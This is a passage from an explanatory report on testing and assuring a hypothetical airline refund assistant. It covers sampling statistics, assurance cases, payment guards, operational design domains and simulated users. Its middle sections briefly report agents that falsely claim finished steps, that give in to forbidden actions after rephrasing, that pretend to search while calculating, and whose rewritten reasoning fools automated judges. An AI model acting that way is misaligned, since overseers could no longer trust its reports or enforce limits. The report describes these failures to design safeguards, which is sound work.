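Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different route. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Under their way of representing that ignorance, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

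*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand, and it would need a billion such hours to have an even chance of a billion more. Likewise, if the airline's model passes all of 3,000 tests, there is an even chance that its next 3,000 conversations, just over a day's traffic, will all go well.

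Fixing faults during testing doesn't much reduce the testing time needed to reach high reliability. Testers find and fix the frequent faults first, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to appear. In the testing records of one military-style command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that increasing total testing time nearly twelvefold raised the estimated time between failures less than fourfold.

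None of this depends on how the software works, so it applies to language models too. But it is an obstacle only where the tolerable failure rate is extremely low. Sifakis rejects random testing because it can't establish rates such as one failure in 100 million hours, but a refund desk doesn't need a rate that low. The airline handles about 114 conversations an hour. If one in 1,000 went wrong, it would have a failure about every nine hours, more than a hundred times the rate at which Butler and Finelli's "low reliability" category begins. If each failure were a wrongly paid refund, the airline would lose at most $500,000 a year, and human staff make mistakes too. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar allowance for robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable machine could reduce the overall risk because surgeons often fail.

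The airline's requirements may differ from one kind of failure to another. At ten cents a test, the 3/*n* rule gives:

| Failures the airline would accept | Rate per conversation | Tests needed, all passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $300 |
| 1 a year | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $300,000 |
| 1 in ten years | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $3 million |
| 1 in a billion hours | 1 in 114 billion | 342 billion | $34 billion |

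A wrong refund might belong in the top row, and revealing a passenger's address to a violent former partner might belong in the third. The airline could still afford the 30 million test conversations in the third row, but it handles that many only in thirty years, so it would have to simulate nearly all of them.

Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly and can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing against their one-in-a-billion requirement takes 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 1.32 years for one that receives one input a day. They cautioned that such slow systems don't usually count as real-time systems, the subject of their paper. They also cautioned that somebody has to check whether each answer is correct, which can take longer than producing it.

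Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence available. They said they had never set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, though later readers often credited them with one. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests practical, which in their view left other doubts as the main constraint, including whether the "oracle", which decides if an output was right, can be trusted.

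### Answers without an agreed test of correctness

For some systems, testers can use a formula as the oracle, the standard for judging whether an output is correct. For example, a controller may read the distance to the car ahead and set a speed. Both are numbers, so a program can check every result. Sifakis calls these technical systems and contrasts them with language models, whose outputs a person has to interpret. A tester can check an answer about the capital of France by looking it up, but judging whether a reply is fair or appropriate depends on the tester's values, so two careful testers may disagree.

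Sifakis compared the evidence that tests can give for different systems. Tests can give conclusive evidence for a flight controller that has a mathematical model, and statistical evidence for a vaccine. Sifakis rated simulated self-driving as "statistical evidence" with a question mark, because programs can check traffic rules but nobody has an adequate method for sampling road situations. He rated ChatGPT as "no objective evidence".

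Agents are even harder to test. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that an agent can give different but equally acceptable responses to the same request, and that a response that suits a product manager may not suit a technical lead. A test that accepts only one output will reject good responses, and loosening it may let bad ones through.

A narrow job removes much of this problem. Sifakis makes an exception for language restricted to a subset with precisely defined meanings. The airline can't restrict what customers write, but it can define the most important outcome precisely. A short program can check whether a customer with a cancelled flight and a $312 fare received $312, however the customer phrased the request. In a simulated conversation, the tester also knows the facts of the case in advance.

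Reviewers must also judge the wording of the reply. With the rulebook in front of them, they will usually agree on whether the assistant invented a baggage rule, but they may not agree on whether it was too curt with a grieving relative. If two conscientious reviewers differ on the tone of one conversation in fifty, a claim that fewer than one in 1,000 has an unacceptable tone has no settled meaning, and more tests won't give it one. Correcting for a judge's error rate doesn't help either, because the correction needs conversations whose labels everyone accepts. The airline can make a bounded claim about payments, and perhaps about invented rules, but should not include tone in the same figure.

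### A narrow job and a general model

Unlike a refund form with drop-down menus, which can do only what someone wrote code for, the refund assistant can give medical advice, because its model was trained on a great deal of medical text. The airline's instructions and permissions don't remove that knowledge. A list of possible failures based on the job description may therefore miss the ones that come from everything else the model has learned.

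McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) offer terms for this problem in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Traditional safety engineering is "downstream" because it assesses a system in the setting where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home has to limit its force around frail residents, while the same robot in a factory mainly needs a reliable way for maintenance staff to switch it off. Work on frontier models is mostly "upstream" because it assesses what a general model can do in any setting, such as help somebody build a weapon.

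Downstream methods trace how the failure of a part could lead to harm, so engineers who use them need to know how the parts fail. They can list the ways a valve sticks, but McDermid and colleagues say that established methods cannot assess general-purpose AI. They also warn of common-mode failures, in which two safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. If the airline used the same model to answer customers and to check the answers, a gap in the model's training could cause both a mistake and the failure to notice it.

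Yet the distinction between upstream and downstream also supports testing in a narrow job. McDermid and colleagues recall that analysing an electric motor was difficult without knowing the vehicle, because the analyst had to consider every arrangement, from driving one wheel to driving a whole axle. Knowing the actual design makes the task easier. Similarly, an airline that tests its own assistant doesn't need to show that the model is safe for chemists or schoolchildren. In some upstream tests, attackers get past a model's safeguards tens of percent of the time, far above targets of one failure in a million, but McDermid and colleagues point out that whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the context of use. A customer who talks the airline's assistant into an undeserved refund still can't get more than $500 from one payment.

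Random tests of the finished assistant also exercise the whole model, including knowledge the job doesn't need. If that knowledge spoiled one in 100 ordinary conversations, a sample of 3,000 would almost certainly reveal it. The sceptics' argument is stronger for failures that ordinary customers almost never trigger, failures that somebody triggers on purpose, and harm done by words alone, which payment limits can't contain.

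### Where the two views part

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Sifakis regards statistical validation, given an adequate theory, as the only realistic approach to testing AI systems. What remains in dispute is largely factual:

- **Future traffic.** Can the airline obtain a sample that resembles next year's conversations, and how quickly does the resemblance fade?
- **Smoothness in practice.** How often does a model's decision change when a customer words the same request differently or adds another turn to the conversation?
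- **Tolerable rates.** Which failures can the airline accept once in 1,000 conversations, and which are so serious that it would need more tests than it has real traffic to draw on?
- **Agreement about failure.** On what share of conversations do informed reviewers disagree, and does that share exceed the failure rate the airline wants to claim?
- **Outside knowledge.** How often does something the model learned elsewhere spoil an ordinary refund conversation, and how much more often when a customer is trying to make that happen?

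## The view that tests support only narrower claims, joined to limits and monitoring

An airline can launch a refund assistant without settling those disputes if it claims less for its tests and relies on other safeguards for the rest. Instead of claiming that the assistant is safe, it might claim that no single payment exceeds $500, that at least 999 in 1,000 ordinary cancellation cases end correctly, and that staff learn of a wrong payment within a day. Ordinary code supports the first claim, sampled tests support the second, and monitoring after release supports the third. People who hold this view accept the arithmetic of sampling and many of the doubts about open text, and conclude that the airline should rely only partly on test results.

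### The argument between the evidence and the claim

Engineers set out this kind of reasoning in an assurance case. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe a hierarchy in which a claim about the whole system rests on smaller claims, which rest on evidence such as measurements and test results. The case also includes an argument for why the evidence supports the claims.

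Suppose the airline claims that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 next year will end in a wrong payment, and its evidence is 3,000 test conversations with no wrong payments. The airline must also argue that the conditions behind the 3/*n* rule, such as realistic tests and an unchanged system, will hold next year. An auditor can check the evidence by repeating the tests, but the argument is harder to check because it concerns the differences between testing and use.

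Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that, for AI agents, the weak point is the argument that test results will hold in use. An organisation can choose a sensible claim, run its tests properly and complete all the documentation, and still have little reason to expect the system to behave in use as it did in the tests.

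Their subject is agents that help commanders track forces and plan operations. They went through 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then asked what each method takes for granted about the system under test, and kept an assumption only if the method's description stated or directly implied it. This left eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken. Several of them are easier to preserve in a refund assistant than in a military headquarters:

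| What established tests assume | How agents weaken it | The refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into kinds and sample each | An agent makes up its own sequence of steps | Few tools, but the steps still matter |
| Testers know what inputs will arrive | An agent chooses what to look up as it runs | Booking records have a fixed format, messages don't |
| The connected systems stay the same | Tools and further agents can join after approval | The airline can freeze the list |
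| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | An early variation changes every later step | Conversations can be independent, steps within one are not |
| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Stored memories alter behaviour without a new version | The airline can start each conversation with no memory |
| The goal stays fixed | An agent may reorder or reinterpret its goals | The task is short and the goal simple |
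| Tested parts predict the whole | Agents pass free text to one another | There is one agent, and the airline can test it whole |
| A person can understand the system and step in | Agents act fast and their reasons are opaque | Nobody can watch 2,740 conversations a day |

Dividing behaviour into kinds can mislead a tester. In a military example, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that protects the main force, an hour before that force attacks. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester who samples one case of each kind may see only the harmless one. Similarly, a refund for a cancelled flight could send $312 to the card that bought the ticket or to a new card named in the message.

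Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses from how agents and test methods work, and ran no experiments of their own. They acknowledge that classified programmes may have filled some of the gaps. Their findings about free text and sequences of steps apply to the airline with little change, but those about long-lived memory and teams of agents apply only if the airline adds such features.

### Claims that tests can still support

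Richard and colleagues found no support in the public record for broad claims about a whole system, but they think narrower claims can be supported as methods mature. They list ten, several of which suit a refund assistant.

One narrower claim is that the agent is fit for a stated role in stated circumstances, an idea borrowed from the operational design domains of self-driving cars. The airline might limit its claim to its own tickets, two languages and customers with a valid booking code, draw its tests from that domain and pass everything else to staff. According to the paper, a battlefield is harder to describe in advance than weather and road types. The difficulty of describing a refund desk is somewhere in between, because the airline can list its fares but can't list every message its customers might send.

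Another claim concerns the trajectory, the whole sequence of messages and tool calls. If the assistant opens three strangers' bookings before it finds the right one and pays the correct $312, a test that checks only the payment will pass it. Automated judges can read the full record, but Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, with its actions unchanged, raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. An ordinary program that checks which bookings the assistant opened avoids this problem. Deciding how many trajectories to test is harder, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* finds no widely accepted standard for it.

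Testers can also measure how much results vary between runs by repeating one task many times with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory. If the assistant resolves a disputed fare correctly in 94 of 100 runs this month and 88 of 100 next month, chance could easily explain the difference. Without measuring this variation, the airline might mistake noise for a decline, or miss a real decline.

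The remaining claim is that software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they take effect, so the agent can propose a forbidden payment but not make it.

Even together, these claims leave some questions that can be answered only once the system is in use. Richard and colleagues therefore treat approval as "a continuing act". Somebody keeps monitoring the system and renewing the decision to use it, the evidence has an expiry condition, and a named person or office is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The airline might withdraw its approval automatically if the model changes or if wrong payments exceed a set number.

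### Limits that need not trust the model

Aircraft engineers rely on a detailed understanding of how flight software works, as well as on tests. Bloomfield and Rushby think such an understanding is out of reach for machine learning, so they try to trust the learned component as little as possible. They surround it with guards, which are simpler components that check its actions and step in when necessary.

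Their clearest example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a block of airspace. AI flies it, but a conventional navigation system tracks its position and a conventional guidance system takes over at the boundary. This works even if nobody knows why the AI steered the wrong way. A self-driving car is harder to safeguard because the safeguard has to locate pedestrians. If it relies on the same AI vision system as the car, it will miss the same pedestrians.

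A limit on refunds can work much like the drone's boundary. In March 2026, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, made such a guard for AI agents generally available (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools blocks every request that no written rule permits. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool with a limit of "$500 or less", but the printed rule permits only amounts below $500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. A script that tried every valid amount, which is practical for a rule like this but not for the model, would find the mistake immediately.

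A $500 cap limits the loss on each payment, whatever the customer writes, but not the number of payments. If a customer asks for the same $312 ten times and the assistant agrees each time, the airline loses $2,808 more than it owed. A second rule could prevent this by capping total refunds on a booking at the price paid. A fault that made the assistant approve everyone could still cost the airline $1.37 million a day, based on 2,740 conversations at $500 each. A daily ceiling on all payments would limit that loss.

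Rules can also check some of the reasons for a refund. The airline's records show whether a flight was cancelled, so the payment software can confirm a cancellation without reading the message. It can't confirm an illness this way. If the model reads a doctor's letter and enters "medical reason: yes" in its request, a rule that looks for "yes" checks only what the model wrote. The rule still depends on the model's reading of the letter, just as the car's guard depends on the perception it is supposed to check.

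Payment rules don't limit the harm from wrong advice. If the assistant tells a customer that her expired passport is valid for travel, the rules don't apply because it hasn't requested a payment, and she may lose far more than $500. Payment limits also don't help people whom the assistant wrongly refuses, and stricter rules will lead to more wrongful refusals.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest reducing this last problem with very small operating domains, or "micro-ODDs", each with its own guard. A car might use radar and emergency braking in dense traffic, and cameras and speed control on a highway, with a simple, dependable detector to choose between them. The airline could do something similar using the booking record. The payment would have to equal the unrefunded fare for a cancelled flight, or match a fixed table for a long delay, and staff would handle everything else. This would leave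 the model little influence over the money, but if the airline took the idea far enough, the assistant would do little more than a refund form that customers fill in by conversation.

### Unreliable parts in a safer system

Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, start from the principle that human error is unavoidable but manageable. Blaming and retraining the person responsible will not by itself stop an error from happening again, so hospitals and airlines also change the procedures and equipment around their staff. Bellay and colleagues want designers to treat AI agents the same way.

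The paper matches twelve familiar causes of human error with weaknesses in agents. Fatigue, for instance, corresponds to a model losing track of earlier instructions when a task needs more context than it can process. An agent may also refuse a forbidden action, rephrase it several times and eventually accept it, or report that it finished five steps when it completed only the first and last. The airline could guard against false reports by having the payment system, rather than the model, send the message that confirms a refund. The paper is a short proposal without experiments, and its analogy is imperfect because every copy of the assistant may misread the same rule on the same day, whereas two clerks will often misread different ones.

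A more formal proposal comes from Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. In an assume-guarantee design, each layer promises a result on the assumption that the layer before it has kept its own promise. Their example is a robot that visits residents in a care home:

1. Before the robot observes anything, the first layer checks its plan against the instructions and the home's policies.
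2. Once the robot has sensor data, the second layer checks whether it may act in the present conditions, and blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way.
3. While the robot moves, the third layer controls its speed and force.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer can do all of this because the necessary information arrives at different times. A refund assistant's information also arrives in stages: first the customer's request, then the booking record, then the proposed payment.

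Each promise holds with some probability, and the chance that at least one fails is no greater than the sum of their individual chances of failing. If three layers each fail at most once in 1,000 runs, the system fails at most three times in 1,000, even if the layers' failures are related.

Someone still has to estimate those probabilities from tests. If the airline ran 3,000 complete conversations without a failure in any layer, it could claim with 95% confidence that the overall failure rate is at most 0.1%. If it instead set a ceiling of 0.1% for each of three layers, each with 95% confidence, the ceilings would add up to 0.3%, and it could guarantee only 85% confidence that all three hold. Separate estimates help the airline find out what went wrong, but they don't give it a tighter overall claim. Bensalem and colleagues list further open problems. The steps within a run depend on one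 another, so standard sampling formulas don't apply to them, and a new model requires fresh estimates.

Explicit rules can work very well within a layer. Bensalem and colleagues cite Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of an agent's actions and achieved perfect compliance on retail and airline benchmarks. Perfect compliance means the agent followed every written rule, which doesn't guarantee that it treated every customer correctly.

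### Guards that have to read

The airline could use a second language model to check each reply and block any that state a made-up baggage rule. This guard also has to interpret free text, so the sceptics' doubts about testing the assistant apply to it too. Bloomfield and Rushby have the least confidence in safeguards built into the answering model, because these rely on the same interpretation of the message. A separate model with different training is better, but they see no feasible way to prove that two such systems fail independently.

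Suppose the assistant gives a made-up rule in one conversation in 1,000, and the guard misses one in 100 of the false replies that staff wrote to test it. Multiplying these rates gives one uncaught error in 100,000 conversations. But if both models get the same ambiguous fare rule wrong, the guard might miss half of the assistant's own mistakes, and the rate would be one in 2,000.

The airline could test the assistant and guard together, but supporting the lower figure would again take 300,000 conversations without a failure. It could instead collect 300 of the assistant's real mistakes and check that the guard catches them all. At one mistake per 1,000 conversations, collecting them would also take about 300,000 conversations. A guard that reads text may make the assistant much safer, but it doesn't reduce the number of conversations needed to prove a low failure rate.

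Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistically valid testing could be enough for some AI systems with a specific function and modest safety requirements. They add that typical AI benchmarks don't meet that standard.

### Who bears the risk while evidence accumulates

Relying on evidence from use means the first customers get the least-tested system. Bloomfield and Rushby defend a version of this practice in aviation. An aircraft type may need a billion flying hours without a catastrophic failure over its lifetime, but only about 100,000 in its first year, when few aircraft are in service. If a design review has made engineers 95% confident that the design contains no faults, they can expect about ten failure-free hours in service for each failure-free hour of testing. So 10,000 hours of testing are enough for the first year, and that year's flying provides evidence for the next.

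Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, objected that this exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that it does, but consider it ethical because the estimated risk is tolerable in every period. But their defence depends on the design review, and they don't think anyone can review a language model that thoroughly. The airline can have that kind of confidence in its payment rules but not in the model. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, without such confidence, a test with no failures gives only an even chance of an equally long run with no failures afterwards.

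The airline can still limit how many people it exposes to failures. If the assistant handles 1% of conversations for a month, about 830 customers will use it. If the true failure rate is 2% instead of the expected 0.1%, about 17 of those conversations will go wrong, compared with about 1,670 at full traffic. Seventeen failures are enough for the airline to notice the problem. A limited release is reasonable when the airline can correct the mistake and compensate the customer, but it is much harder to defend when the failure reveals someone's address to a violent former partner.

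Monitoring also misses failures that nobody reports, and overpaid customers are less likely to complain than underpaid ones. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend tracking early warnings too, such as how often a car passes within a metre of a pedestrian. The airline could count how often the assistant opens more than one booking, or how often the payment software blocks a request.

How much the airline learns from this depends on how many different faults cause the failures. Koopman's example, scaled to the airline, compares two assistants that each fail once in 1,000 conversations. The first has 100 faults, each of which affects one conversation in 100,000. Over a year of a million conversations, each fault causes about ten failures, so the airline can find and fix nearly all of the faults. The second has 100,000 faults, each of which affects one conversation in 100 million. It also fails about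 1,000 times in the year, but nearly every failure has a different cause, and fixing them all would lower the failure rate by only about 1%.

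## Whether the expected inputs can be described and sampled

A claim that the refund assistant fails in at most one conversation in 1,000 means little until the airline states which conversations it covers. The airline then has to draw tests from those conversations in realistic proportions, so it needs what Zhao calls an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs. The airline will eventually learn the true profile from monitoring, but before launch it has to estimate the profile from a written description, old records, a trial or simulation.

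### Measured attributes and judged ones

Engineers can measure most attributes of a car's operational design domain with instruments or read them from maps. A rain gauge gives millimetres per hour, a map gives the road type and speed limit, and two engineers who check the same street will record the same values. Weather services also publish how often it rains, so estimating the share of rainy conditions takes almost no extra work.

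The attributes of a refund conversation are a mixture:

| Attribute | How the airline can establish it | Where this goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A program counts the words | Almost never |
| State of the booking | The airline's records show it | The customer gives no code, or the wrong one |
| Language | Software recognises it | One message mixes two languages |
| Type of document | Software reads the format, but someone has to read the content | A blurred photo could be a doctor's letter or a receipt |
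| Intent | A person or another model judges it | One message has two purposes |

The customer's intent matters most and is the hardest to classify. A customer may write that she couldn't fly because her mother was in hospital, and that the airline then cancelled the flight anyway. Some readers will classify this as illness and others as a cancellation, which have different refund rules.

The list of attributes also has no natural end. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) gives American military testers tables of attributes for users, prompts, documents and answers. The entries for prompts include jargon, typing errors, false assumptions and multiple instructions. O'Brien warns that even the simplest system soon has too many factors to test, so testers must choose which ones to include. Adding ten yes-or-no attributes to the airline's refund reason, fare, language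 and booking state raises the number of combinations from 480 to about 490,000, and adding twenty raises it to about 500 million. Testing each of those 500 million once would take as many conversations as the airline handles in 500 years.

### Three attempts to write the domain down

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023; republished June 2026) proposed operational design domains for AI systems in general. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design, and Khlaaf argues that assessing a general model for every conceivable use is as unproductive as assessing a "generic" vehicle. The proposed domain has five headings: the application, the people involved, the route by which harm could arise (such as training data or an interface), protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at stake.

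Assessors consider combinations of headings, ask what could go wrong in each, and record the hazards. The airline might combine "end user", "disability" and "input data", and realise that the assistant could reveal one passenger's wheelchair request to another. This produces a list of hazards to test for, but not example messages or how often they would occur. Khlaaf left the likelihood of harm out of scope and ran no tests.

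*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a method for generating test cases from an "agent operational envelope". The envelope has five parts: the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, the conditions that must always hold, the regulations that apply, and how independently it may act. Tuan and Sanyal derive it from an ontology, which is a structured, machine-readable account of an industry's concepts and rules. For each regulation, their algorithm writes at least two scenarios, one in which the agent should apply the regulation and one in which it should spot a violation. If the rule has a numerical threshold, the algorithm adds cases just above and below it. Other scenarios test business calculations and attempts to misuse each permitted action.

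In their pilot, a language model wrote 1,800 scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare, with four different kinds of background information. Tuan and Sanyal checked the scenarios against 125 regulatory requirements and 25 faults that they had planted in the agents:

| What the model received | Requirements covered | Planted faults detected in runs |
|---|---|---|
| Role and industry only | 41% | 48% |
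| Invented customer personas | 33% | 53% |
| Loose excerpts from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| The structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

The structured ontology reliably beat only the personas on coverage, and it did not improve fault-finding. Each set of 30 scenarios could have covered all 25 requirements on its checklist, but even the best method missed about half. Tuan, who founded the company that develops the platform, designed both the ontology and the checklist.

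For the airline, the proposed release rule has a further problem. It approves an agent that passes 95% of its scenarios, but the rulebook determines the number of scenarios, so a rule gets at least two whether it affects one customer in 100,000 or half of them. A 95% pass rate therefore shows how well the agent handles the rules, and the agent's failure rate in use could be almost anything.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, adds the missing frequencies. The tester divides the domain into classes, states how common each value is, and uses simple functions to describe how one attribute depends on another. Software then calculates the probability of every combination of values and draws test cases at random. Finally, it replaces each class with a specific value, so "fast", defined as 50 to 150 km/h, might become 87 km/h.

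The accuracy a test measures depends on how often each kind of input appears in it. If a program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs in pictures, a tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. Either tester could have reached that figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs in that ratio.

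Wiesbrock demonstrated the method on a simplified railway with weather, signals, stations and two level crossings. The model produced plausible scenes, though many of its frequencies were assumptions. The method has not yet had a full trial on an AI system, and nobody has used it on a language model. An airline that tried it would soon lack the frequencies it needs, because no public agency counts the reasons people give for requesting refunds.

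The classes also have to be fine enough. Wiesbrock's criterion is to keep dividing them until every case within a class is equally likely to fail, but the paper concedes that this is hardly possible to do systematically. It may be harder still with text, because two messages in the same class can differ in ways that affect the model's output but that no tester has noticed.

### Whose categories?

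Ryan and McDermid (2024) address that last difficulty in a short position paper, *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* They argue that people describe a domain by the variations they notice, whereas a learned system responds to patterns in arrays of numbers. Their example is a vision program that labelled street art on a building as a bus. Fog makes driving hard for people, but it may not be what makes an image hard for software. Tests that follow the human description can therefore miss dangerous cases and create false confidence. Ryan and McDermid would rather investigate the model to find where its own domain ends, though they are unsure how feasible that is.

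The argument was made for vision systems, without an experiment, but it also applies to text. The airline would sort its tests by fare and refund reason, but the assistant's mistakes might depend on whether the flight number comes before or after the date, which nobody at the airline would think to record.

Like the sceptics' point about smoothness, this is an objection to testing by category. It applies much less to testing on a random sample of real traffic, because that sample contains whatever features affect the model, whether or not anyone has named them. If the airline could draw such a sample, it would hardly need to describe the expected inputs. Before launch it has no real traffic to sample, so it has to use a substitute.

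### Old logs, a beta test and simulated users

The airline can start with its records of customers chatting with human staff, which give realistic proportions of questions about cancellations, delays and fare disputes. But people write differently to a machine. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared messages that customers sent to human agents and to chatbots. The messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how informative or clear they were.

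Zhang and Yu then trained a small model to recognise customers' intentions from 13,000 messages to human agents, and tested it on messages to chatbots. Adding training messages rewritten to be blunter or more formal improved its accuracy by 2.9%. Style therefore makes some difference, though not a large one in this experiment.

Logs of conversations with an earlier AI system are a better source of expected inputs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, July 2026) describes how OpenAI uses them. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. They use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will reply badly after release. They tried this on several releases, using about 1.3 million conversations in total.

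Across the releases, when the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results, but these did about as well overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst forecast was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error.

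Williams and colleagues also separated errors caused by the change in traffic from errors caused by the test set-up. They ran GPT-5.4 on its own real traffic as well as on the older conversations. Any difference between the two runs had to come from the change in traffic, and any difference between the run on real traffic and live use had to come from the set-up. Most of the largest errors came from the set-up. With a perfect set-up, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Using WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, raised the average error from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold.

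This is the best evidence so far that past traffic can represent future traffic. If the refund assistant's traffic drifted enough to cause a 2.5-fold error, a predicted failure rate of 0.1% would turn out to be 0.25%, which the airline could probably accept. But ChatGPT was much the same product before and after each release, and Williams and colleagues warn against relying on their result when a model gains new abilities. An airline that replaces staff with software for the first time is making a bigger change, and has no earlier AI conversations to replay.

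If the assistant handles a random 1% of traffic in a beta test, the airline will collect about 830 messages in a month, all from real customers who know they are writing to a machine. A type of request that makes up 1% of traffic will appear about eight times, so the airline can conclude only that the type's share is probably between 0.4% and 1.9%. A trial in March also reveals little about what customers ask at Christmas, and if the airline invites volunteers instead of choosing customers at random, they will mostly be people who like trying new software.

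The remaining source of test inputs is a second language model that plays the customer. It can produce any number of conversations, but these don't show how many real passengers will want a seat fee refunded. Someone has to specify how common each kind of request will be, because the simulation supplies only the wording.

Simulated users don't write much like real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators. On a 0-to-100 index of how closely behaviour, task outcomes and ratings matched those of people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The simulators gave all their details at once, stayed polite and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, which made the agent's job easier and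 its success rate higher than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study on the same set of tasks, also concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for real ones.

The people in Zhou's study were paid participants following a script. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares a simulator with real customers at Nubank, a Brazilian bank, using 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones for each of four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of the real conversations, compared with 22% of the simulated ones. The simulator ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The worst version's failure score was 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 with real customers.

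Nubank uses the simulator only to choose which versions to test live, and it seems good enough for that. After one round of simulated tests, the bank tried a new model on real customers, and the share who solved their problem without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points. An airline could similarly use a simulator to compare two drafts of its instructions, but shouldn't use it to estimate a failure rate.

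### Reweighting a profile that was wrong

Suppose the airline tests 3,000 conversations in the proportions of its old chat logs. Requests to refund a seat fee make up 1% of them. After launch they turn out to be 5% of real traffic. The assistant does badly on these requests because the rules are complicated:

| Request | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | Share of real traffic | Contribution to the real rate |
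|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat fee | 30 | 6 | 20% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Everything else | 2,970 | 3 | 0.1% | 95% | 0.1% |
| Total | 3,000 | 9 | 0.3% | 100% | 1.1% |

The airline would expect 3,000 failures a year from the raw result of 0.3%, and about 11,000 after reweighting. Reweighting doesn't require rerunning any tests, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on only 30 seat-fee conversations. Six failures in 30 are compatible with a true seat-fee failure rate from about 8% to 39%, which puts the overall rate between roughly 0.5% and 2%. If the airline ran 300 seat-fee tests and 60 failed, the range for the overall rate would narrow to 0.9% to 1.3%.

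Reweighting corrects the share of each category but not the mix of messages within it. If the 30 test messages were politely worded and the real ones are curt, the 20% may be wrong. Reweighting also can't help with a kind of request that never appeared in the tests, since there is no result to multiply.

### When the assistant changes its own traffic

The assistant might have increased the share of seat-fee requests. Few people will wait twenty minutes to discuss a $15 fee with a member of staff, but many will type one line to a program that answers immediately. The old logs accurately recorded demand under the old service, so a larger sample of them would not have revealed the change.

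Failures can also change the mix of requests. Customers whom the assistant wrongly refuses may ask again, which makes the requests it handles worst more common. Or people with complicated cases may learn to telephone instead, leaving the assistant with the easy ones. Williams and colleagues can't capture these reactions by replaying conversations, because the users' messages are already fixed.

The airline can test its profile as a forecast of real use. Before launch, it would write down its categories, the share of conversations it expects in each, and the failure rate it predicts for each. After launch, it would sort a random sample of real conversations in the same way, have the same judge assess them, and compare the results with the forecast.

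If the shares are wrong but the failure rates within each category are right, reweighting is enough. If the rates within a category also differ between testing and use, the airline should run the real customer messages through its test set-up. If they fail there as often as they did in use, the test messages were unrealistic or the category was too broad. If they fail less often, the problem is in the set-up, perhaps because the simulated booking system never times out.

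If the airline predicted a failure rate of 0.1% and the true rate was 0.25%, it would have to judge about 5,000 real conversations to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference. That is two days of full traffic, or six months of a trial that handles 1% of conversations.

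## Whether rewording a request changes the result

An airline may forecast how many customers will ask for a seat fee refund without knowing how they will word the request. One may write "I paid for a window seat and got a middle one, please refund the fee", and another "stuck in the middle after paying for a window, want my money back". If the refund assistant pays one of them and refuses the other, a test that used only one of these messages is weak evidence of how the assistant handles the same request in other words. Researchers use the term "prompt sensitivity" for changes in the result when somebody rewords or reformats an input without changing its meaning.

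### Wording, formatting and scoring

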